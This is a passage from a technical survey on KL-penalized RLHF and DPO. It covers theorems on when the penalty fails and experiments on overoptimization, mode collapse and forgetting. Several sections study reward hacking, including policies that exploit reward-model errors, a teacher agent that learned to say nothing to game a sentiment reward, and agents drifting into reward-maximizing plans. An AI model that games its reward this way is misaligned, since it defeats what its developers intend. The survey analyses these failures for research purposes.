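The evidence supports Dymetman's suggestion that the language-model literature rediscovered the older results more strongly for the solution than for the objective. Ziegler and colleagues state, without a derivation or citation, that the optimal policy is the tilted distribution. They could have adapted this result from *Sequence Tutor*, which contains the token-by-token version, or derived it themselves in a few lines.

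They also used the formula to estimate the highest reward achievable at each divergence, by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/β). This is essentially Kappen's method of averaging over unsteered trajectories, and it ran into the same limit, because at large divergences the estimate would have needed more samples than they could draw. Reweighting samples is a standard statistical technique, so independent rediscovery is a reasonable explanation here, though not for the penalty itself, whose source they name.

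The estimate also served as a check on PPO. After two million continuations, the trained policy was still well short of the best achievable reward, and longer training closed most of the gap. In 2019, OpenAI used the formula only to judge results in a small experiment. DPO could later use it to avoid PPO.

### Which changes did the authors announce?

When a method moves between fields, its users may drop an assumption deliberately or without knowing it was there. The papers give some evidence of which happened.

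| Earlier assumption | What changed | Did the authors say so? |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is physical, uniform or the previous policy | It is a network trained on data | Yes, in 2017, as a main contribution |
| The next step depends only on the current state | It depends on the whole sequence so far | Yes, in 2017 |
| An action can have random outcomes | Each token leads to exactly one next text | Yes, in 2017 |
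| The designer knows the true reward | The reward is incomplete, or learned from people | Yes, from 2017 onward |
| An action affects later situations | The episode ends after one reply | Stated in 2022, but not as a change |
| The penalty measures the effort of control | It measures distance from a trained model | No |

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques and colleagues call their system non-Markovian, meaning that the next note depends on the whole melody and not just on the last note. That label depends on what counts as the state. Their own equations define the state as everything written so far, so the Markov property holds automatically. They also note that the transitions are deterministic.

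They also acknowledged that designers often cannot fully trust hand-made rewards. Two years later, Jaques and colleagues added that the true reward in dialogue is unknown. The OpenAI papers went further by learning the reward from comparisons, which they presented as their main purpose.

The move to single replies received much less attention. In the dialogue study, the person's answer became part of the next state, so the chatbot's reply could affect the rest of the conversation. Ziegler and colleagues drew each prompt from a dataset and ended the episode with the reply, without comparing this setup to the conversations in the paper they were following. Ouyang and colleagues named the simplification, calling their setting a "bandit environment", the usual term for a problem with one decision and no later consequences. By then it was an established convention, and they gave no argument for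 it.

Nobody announced that the KL penalty had stopped representing control effort. Jaques and colleagues describe KL control as maximizing reward while staying close to a prior policy, which is faithful to Todorov's equations but omits the interpretation of the KL divergence as a control cost. The OpenAI researchers worked from that description, so they may never have known about this interpretation.

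## Theorems on what follows when the inherited assumptions fail

Earlier sections discussed two departures from the older theory, random transitions and near-certain preferences. Language-model developers face three more: an imperfect reward, a reference policy that only imitates people, and data that omit many possible replies. Theorems show how each can make the KL penalty fail.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

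Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as r = v + e, where v is a reply's true value and e is the reward model's error. Whether a small KL divergence limits the harm that e can do depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than exp(−ax) for every positive a. Power laws are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution.

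The KL divergence averages over the policy's own replies, so a reply that the policy seldom gives adds little to it, even if the reference model almost never gives that reply. Suppose some group of replies has a reference probability of one in a million, and the policy gives the group 1%, scaling everything else down evenly. The divergence is

0.01 log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 log(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

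If the reward model overrates these replies by 1,000, the average reward rises by 10, while the KL penalty at β = 1 is 0.08.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general version. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence below ε. To prove this, they pick a threshold x and give replies with rewards above x a total probability of c/x, which adds about c or more to the average. The divergence is at most roughly (c/x) log(1/P(r > x)). With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence shrinks to zero as x rises. The table shows this for c = 10.

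| Threshold x | Policy's probability of exceeding x | KL if P(r > x) = x⁻³ | KL if P(r > x) = e⁻ˣ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the same gain in reward needs less and less divergence, but with the exponential tail it always needs about one nat per unit of reward. In the exponential case, the penalty therefore outweighs the gain when β is well above 1.

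If v is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference model also has almost the same average v. The average learned reward can therefore grow without limit while the average true value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The exact solution also fails with heavy-tailed rewards, because Z is infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution does not exist and the objective has no maximum.

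### When light tails rescue the penalty

The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The tilt is exp(r/β) = exp(v/β) exp(e/β), and independence lets the two factors act separately, so the true value has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward. The errors only use up some of the divergence. If v and e are normal with equal variances, half of it comes from selecting high errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if v also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value grows without bound as β falls to zero, provided Z is finite at every positive β.

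Independence is a strong condition, but it isn't enough to require only that the error average zero at every v. In a counterexample from the same paper, v is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when v lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. This reward is light-tailed and correct on average at every v. But almost all of the highest scores go to middling replies with large positive errors, so the average true value levels off however hard one optimizes. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, though a direct calculation gives 1.

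Keeping only replies whose reward exceeds a threshold also fails under heavy tails. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, a very high reward nearly always comes from a very large error. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept replies therefore returns to the reference model's average.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

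(1/(α − 1)) log( average under p of (p/q)^(α−1) ).

The Rényi divergence weights large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. For α = 2, the logarithm contains the average of p/q, which for the power law in the table rises from about 10,000 to about a million as the KL falls. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed bound on the Rényi divergence also bounds the average learned reward, provided that the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ. Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, which grows as a power of log n. Both bounds apply to the learned reward, so they limit how large a spurious gain can be but don't show that any of the gain is real.

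A reward model with a limited context window can score only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded, but they can still look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested for this by scoring 16,000 replies from Llama 7B-chat with the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and found a roughly normal distribution. When they scored random strings of tokens instead, the distribution looked normal for a smaller reward model and was ambiguous for Starling.

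They also searched for strings that Starling overrated. The best one scored 1.9 above Llama's average, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Raising its probability to 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and increase the average reward by only 0.02, very different from the one-in-a-million example. Zhang and colleagues also report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to build heavy tails into the rewards for their experiments.

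So the theorem's main condition does not seem to hold for the reward models people have examined, and a developer can enforce a bound by clipping the reward. Clipping has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are, because it removes the policy's incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about the independence assumption, which they think real errors violate. They suspect that this violation, rather than heavy tails, explains the overoptimization others have measured.

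### A reference that imitates people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that when the reward is flawed, a policy close to the reference model may still not behave much as people do, because the reference model is only an imitation of people.

Let h be the people's policy, q the model that imitates them, and p the policy trained with the KL penalty. Pretraining makes KL(h, q) small and the penalty makes KL(p, q) small, but neither limits KL(p, h). For example, if people never take a certain action and q gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, KL(h, q) is only 0.001 nats. If p takes that action half the time, KL(p, q) is 2.8 nats and KL(p, h) is infinite.

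A good imitation will contain many such probabilities, because in an unfamiliar situation the data do not show what people would refuse to do. Cohen and colleagues make this precise for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could have produced the observed behaviour and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. They prove that once an event happens for the first time, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward, and its total divergence from the imitator is limited by the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and the target value, plus a constant.

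The proof pairs each program that describes people with a modified program that behaves identically until the event and then switches to maximizing reward. If the change takes k extra bits, the modified program has at least 2⁻ᵏ times the original's prior weight. The data cannot reduce that ratio, because the two programs have made the same predictions so far. The imitator must therefore give the switch some probability, and a policy that always switches adds at most k bits of divergence, or 0.69k nats, over its entire future.

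More training data hardly helps. It only reduces the number of events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events keep occurring. The complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the result also depends on the size of k, which includes the code for a search over plans. That code could easily run to hundreds of bits. This is far more than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a single continuation in some experiments, but it is small for an agent allowed a similar amount at each of a thousand steps. The result is therefore more worrying for long-running agents than for chatbots that write one reply.

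For evidence, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral-8x7B played the student and served as the reference model. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment, and a hard limit kept its divergence from the reference model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1). The first few empty replies used much of the budget, but they made further silence likely under the reference model. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the reference model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

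Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from that of real people than from that of the model trained to imitate them. The experiment supports the claim that a small one-time divergence can cause a model to persist in simple, unhuman behaviour. It does not test whether the best plans are simple enough for the theorem to matter, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

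The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people being imitated assigns it. If three plausible models assign an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator assigns it 0. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the people's, so KL(p, h) can't exceed the divergence measured from the imitator. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

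### Replies that the data do not cover

A penalty also has to be measured before it can constrain the policy, and measuring KL(p, q) requires samples from the policy, which DPO never draws.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use this gap to construct a case where DPO fails. Suppose the reference model produces each of two equally good replies half the time and never produces a third. At β = 1, a policy that gives each of the two a probability of 0.452 has an implicit reward of −0.1 for both. The difference is zero, as it should be, so DPO's loss is at its minimum. But the policy gives the remaining 0.095 to the third reply, and its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite because the reference model never produces that reply.

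DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, which means that p(y)/q(y) stays below some constant C for every policy p and every reply y, where q is the reference model. Song and colleagues show that, under this condition, DPO's shortfall is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on the reference model's replies.

Two-stage training with online sampling needs a weaker assumption, because the penalty applies to whatever the policy produces. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's divergence from the reference model cannot exceed 2R/β. The best policy must do at least as well as the reference model after the penalty, and it can gain at most 2R in reward. C then has to hold only for policies within that bound.

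The weaker condition can still be demanding. The policy in the first example had a divergence of only 0.08 nats but a probability ratio of 10,000. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that PPO with a fixed reward model needs the same near-impossible coverage of prompts and replies as DPO. They recommend using cautious reward estimates when the data are fixed and, where possible, collecting new comparisons on deliberately varied replies.

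In practice, the divergence in the DPO counterexample will be finite, because neural language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero. Shared parameters can also make good unrated replies more likely. In another example from Song and colleagues, three replies start out equally likely, and the middle one's features are the average of the other two's. Suppose their rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the data compare only the last two. DPO at β = 1 then raises the probability of the unseen best reply from 0.33 to 0.67, while the preferred reply falls to 0.24 and the rejected one to 0.09. The outcome depends on whether the features that separate the rated replies also predict the quality of the unrated ones.

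Song and colleagues also measured the divergence from the reference model on a summarization task. With DPO, it was 45 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 69 nats for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. They then added a KL penalty on fresh samples, which needs no new labels, and called the result hybrid preference optimization. The divergences fell to 27 and 49 nats, and the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the summaries to a baseline rose from 42% to 46% for the smaller model and from 44% to 50% for the larger. DPO's divergence was therefore larger than with an enforced penalty, but still far from infinite.

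### A penalty that grows with the error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is the wrong penalty for a fixed dataset even when training can enforce it. A reward model trained on samples from q is accurate on average for q. To bound its error for another policy p, they use the coverage coefficient

C(p) = average under p of p(y)/q(y).

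If ε is the root-mean-square error under q, the average error under p is at most about ε√C(p), by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. A penalty of βC(p) grows faster than this bound, and ε√C(p) − βC(p) never exceeds ε²/(4β), so the policy cannot gain much by exploiting errors. A KL penalty can't give this protection, because the KL divergence can stay small while C(p) becomes huge.

C(p) is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant shift and scale, so Huang and colleagues call their method chi-squared preference optimization. The method replaces log(p/q) in DPO's loss with p/q + log(p/q) and limits extreme values. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can push probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula for the implicit reward no longer holds.

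The new term greatly limits how far a reply's probability can rise. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL solution can multiply a reply's odds by up to e²⁰, or 485 million, while the chi-squared solution can multiply its probability by up to roughly 1 + 1/β, or 21.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four possible replies. A safe reply has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. Two rare replies, with reference probabilities of 0.0005 each, have rewards of 1 and 0, but the learner doesn't know which is which. A common reply with a reward of 0 has the remaining probability. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons will contain neither rare reply about 13% of the time, and the learner may then guess wrong about which is better. If it does, DPO with β = 0.072 would give the zero-reward rare reply the same probability as the safe one, nearly a half, while the chi-squared method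 would give it about 0.4%. A larger β would prevent this, but Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which no β works.

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimal policy for the new penalty, and that implicit rewards are bounded. Under these assumptions, the number of comparisons needed to do nearly as well as some good policy p* grows with C(p*) alone. This requirement, called single-policy coverage, is much easier to satisfy than coverage of every policy the model could represent. The Bradley-Terry assumption is essential, because they also prove that if preferences can be circular, no algorithm can succeed in general with single-policy coverage, however many comparisons it has.

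In a summarization test with a one-billion-parameter model at a standard setting (β = 0.05 and one pass through the data), the new method's summaries beat a baseline 56.5% of the time and DPO's 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the new method won 48.0% of the time and DPO 38.0%. With four passes at β = 0.005, the new method won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%, partly because the same β is a stronger penalty in the new method. The results suggest that the theoretical weakness matters when developers train for too long or penalize too little, and that ordinary tuning avoids much of it.

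### Learning from fewer samples

KL regularization also limits the loss from small reward errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of s across replies, optimizing the wrong reward leaves the policy about s²/(2β²) nats from the true optimum. Its shortfall on the penalized objective is β times that, or about s²/(2β). At β = 1, an error of 0.1 leads to a shortfall of 0.005. Without the penalty, the same error can make the policy switch entirely from the best reply to one about 0.1 worse.

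Sampling errors shrink as 1/√n, so the regularized shortfall shrinks as 1/n. Reaching a shortfall of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε samples, compared with 1/ε² for unregularized learning. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) presents the first such guarantee for one-step problems such as RLHF. In its bound, the reference model's coverage sets a minimum number of samples but does not multiply the 1/ε term.

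*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) extends the rate to fixed datasets and proves that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for near-optimal learning. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains the same rate for the forward KL. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same coverage condition.

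This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who find the KL penalty too weak for single-policy coverage. But they measure success by the true reward alone, whereas the newer theorems use the reward minus the KL penalty. The newer algorithms also add explicit pessimism about uncertain rewards, which standard RLHF lacks. And for rewards between 0 and 1, the regularized optimum's coverage coefficient can be as large as exp(1/β), which is again 485 million at β = 0.05.

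For problems with many steps, the sharpest bound comes from Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a learner can try any of K state-action pairs and plans over about H steps. Up to logarithmic factors, Liu proves that it needs

K H³ / (ε × max(ε, β))

samples, and that no algorithm can do better except when ε is so large that the problem is nearly trivial. Earlier bounds with the 1/ε rate had H⁵. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, regularization reduces the number of samples by a factor of ten. Once ε exceeds β, the formula becomes KH³/ε², the same as without regularization.

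The proof tracks errors along the learner's path instead of adding up the worst case at each step. The factor H³ arises because the same error counts each time the learner revisits a state. In Liu's simulations on small problems, the shortfall stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted rate.

Liu assumes known rewards and unknown transitions, the reverse of a chatbot's situation. The bound better fits an agent whose tools respond unpredictably, but if the agent's state is its whole transcript, K is enormous. None of these bounds covers a reward model that stays wrong no matter how much data it is trained on.

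The faster rate also requires that the goal be the regularized optimum itself. Liu notes that if the penalty is only a means of finding the policy with the highest reward, β must be about ε/(H log n) for n actions and a uniform reference. That is smaller than ε in any problem of interest, so the advantage disappears. When β is very large, the reference model is already nearly optimal for the regularized objective, and the learner needs no data.

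## Experiments that vary the penalty, the reference or the data

The theorems on sample size assume that the reward estimate improves as data accumulate, but a frozen reward model's errors remain, and the policy can learn to exploit them during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first extensive measurements of the resulting damage.

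### How the true reward rises and then falls

Measuring the effect with human raters would have required a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT instead and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies with PPO or best-of-n sampling.

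The proxy reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d),

PPO: R = d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. The gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak under the first formula, and at e² (about 7.4) times under the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

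Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, widening the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how much each update changes the policy, so even the runs without a penalty were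 partly constrained.

The gold reward fell, which would not have happened if the errors were independent and normally distributed. This fits with what Kwa and colleagues suspect, that real errors are not independent. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

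The gold reward model is a convenient substitute for people, but it has the same architecture as the proxies and may make the same errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what they want, and its models are now obsolete. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaces the single budget with two, one for divergence and one for preference data, so that we can calculate how much divergence a given dataset can support. However, the paper is mainly theoretical and treats accurate scaling laws as a future goal.

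### DPO overoptimizes too

DPO's results follow a similar curve, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

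With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest deteriorated little or not at all with IPO. This agrees with the theoretical case for IPO.

Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences had no discernible relationship with the quality of the summaries the models wrote. A developer therefore could not rely on this training statistic to detect the decline.

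### PPO, DPO and fresh samples

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO compared it with PPO on movie reviews, using GPT-2 Large and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward at every KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier. No policy can achieve higher reward at a given divergence than the tilted distribution for the true reward. PPO's lower reward therefore shows that those runs optimized their objective poorly, but it is little evidence of what better-tuned PPO could achieve. In a summarization test with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

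Later researchers paid more attention to where the replies came from. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three papers suggesting that training on the current policy's samples (online) often works better than training on a fixed dataset (offline). Swamy and colleagues found similar results in their summarization experiments.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how fresh the training samples were by changing how often the model that generated them received the latest parameters. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored replies to ordinary requests.

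| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% |

In mathematics, refreshing the generator every 100 updates matched fully online training, and the choice between DPO and GRPO hardly mattered. On ordinary requests, DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval, but GRPO did better on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Offline DPO scored much lower on every test.

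Some of the DPO runs updated the reference model along with the generator, so part of the improvement could come from a weaker effective penalty. Language models judged the replies to ordinary requests, and these judges may share preferences with the reward model that guided training.

Online training can also partly replace the penalty, but only for mistakes that the reward can detect. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a narrow audio task with a strict output format. With GRPO, 100% of outputs had the correct format even at β = 0, but DPO had serious problems when β was low. GRPO samples from the current policy, so each formatting error immediately receives a reward of −1, while DPO never samples the malformed replies.

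### Does the penalty preserve variety?

*Sample What You Say* (2026) cites several studies in which post-training made models' output less varied. It also describes an experiment in which models asked to draw at random kept giving the same answer, although they could describe the correct distribution. The repetition increased with each stage of post-training.

A KL penalty is supposed to prevent this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every action nonzero probability, so does the optimal policy, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a trillion.

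GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that with common settings the optimal policy is itself collapsed. They base this on the optimal policy's odds between two replies, which equal the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between the replies' rewards.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, X and Y, and the reference model gives X a probability of 9%, Y 1%, and wrong answers 90%. If both solutions earn the same reward, X stays nine times as likely as Y for every β. As β falls, the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero, and the probabilities of X and Y approach 90% and 10%. If the reward model scores X 0.01 higher than Y, then at β = 0.001 the odds of X over Y grow by a further factor of 22,000, which leaves Y with almost no probability.

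Switching to a forward KL penalty does not solve the problem. The optimal policy is then

p(y) = β q(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Two replies with equal rewards again keep the reference model's odds.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a fix called mode anchored reward augmentation. It picks a good reply that has high probability under the reference model and raises the rewards of other good replies so that all of them are equally probable under the target. In the example, it would raise Y's reward by β log 9, which is 0.22 at β = 0.1, and the optimal policy would then give X and Y 50% each. They report that the method improved variety without reducing quality, both in language models and in a model that generates molecules.

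Their title overstates the case when correct answers all earn the same reward. The objective then preserves exactly the variety that the reference model had among correct answers and removes mostly wrong ones. It cannot balance the correct answers if the reference model did not. But when rewards are unequal and β is small, the objective itself causes the collapse.

Imperfect optimization can reduce variety even further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests policies that choose each token based only on the previous one, so they can't represent the target exactly. At β = 0.02, 99.6% of their sequences were valid, but they had almost no variety, and their average forward KL from the target was 5.86. The best forward-KL fit had a divergence of 0.95, but 43% of its sequences were valid. The pattern held for all eight random base models.

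Training dynamics can also favour replies that are already common. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to reward maximization itself. Frequently sampled outcomes receive more of the learning signal, which makes them more frequent still. For example, suppose a policy has a separate logit for each reply and gives X 30% and Y 10%. If X and Y have equal rewards, a plain policy-gradient step raises X's logit three times as much as Y's. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) applies a related correction to continuous outcomes, aiming for probabilities proportional to reward.

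Another option is to specify the desired variety. *MaD-RL* (2026) sets target shares for the languages in which a model solves mathematics problems or writes programs. With equal shares as the target, every version matched the target better than the best run trained only for correctness, but lost 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on first attempts. Some of that loss is unavoidable if the target moves probability away from a model's strongest programming languages.

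Some evidence also favours the penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports experiments in which variety declined continuously without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some variety but lowered training accuracy. The paper concludes that the penalty is worthwhile when the base model is already capable, but that it can stop a weak model from learning.

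### Forgetting without a penalty

The penalty is also supposed to protect abilities that the reward does not measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their performance on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much more.

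Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning stays near the starting model because it learns from that model's own samples. They prove that, under idealized conditions and with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. KL-penalized training converges to the same policy as β approaches zero. Real updates can depart from this ideal, as the example with X and Y shows.

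They tested the explanation on a small network that had to tell odd digits from even ones, where any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. The network had also learned to classify clothing, which made forgetting easy to measure. The forward KL from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the reverse KL and at most 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. Supervised learning on labels designed to give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

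*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the penalty's contribution on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for the larger models, with a small penalty (β = 0.05) in the GRPO runs. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | Gain, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss on other tasks, supervised | Loss on other tasks, GRPO |
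|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models also forgot little during supervised fine-tuning when they generated new training examples at the start of each pass through the data. Fresh samples therefore seem to account for most of the protection against forgetting.

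Both studies used rewards for verifiably correct answers, so their results may not apply to a policy that exploits a learned reward model. InstructGPT lost performance on public benchmarks even with a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues also found in a simulation that a model trained with reinforcement learning begins to forget when the new task is far from anything it already does.

### KL as a measure of change

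The two studies disagree about how well KL predicts forgetting. Across all their models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which means KL accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Pooling tasks with replies of different lengths may weaken the correlation, but even within a single task, a higher divergence did not always come with more forgetting. When Llama 3.2 1B learned general knowledge from its own correct answers, the divergence was 39 and the model lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When it learned from a larger model's answers, the divergence was 48, but it lost 28.9 points.

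Gao and colleagues had already warned against using KL to compare different methods. PPO reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar gain in reward, and KL can grow through changes unrelated to reward. Small, targeted changes can also substantially alter behaviour while KL stays low.

In a simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026), a developer who watched only the KL would be more alarmed by a harmless shift than by a new behaviour. The reference is a normal distribution, and the policy adopts the new behaviour by moving 5% of its probability to a cluster six standard deviations away. This adds only about 0.05 nats to the forward KL, however distant the cluster is. It adds about 0.7 nats to the reverse KL, and would add more if the cluster were further away. The harmless shift moves the whole distribution by two standard deviations and adds 2 nats to either measure.

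### Changing the penalty for reasoning tasks

When a program can check the answers, reward model errors are no longer a reason for a KL penalty, but the penalty still reduces accuracy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty on the whole policy, in either direction, always leaves the optimal policy with some chance of giving a wrong answer.

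The size of this gap depends on the problem and on β. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The optimal policy with a reverse KL penalty then solves it 96% of the time at β = 0.1 but only 13% at β = 0.2. If the reference model solves a problem 60% of the time, the optimal policy's success rate is above 99% at both settings, so a penalty that does no harm on easy problems can still prevent a model from learning to solve hard ones reliably.

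Removing a small penalty may change little in practice. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GRPO improved arithmetic performance about as much with β = 0.05 as with no penalty.

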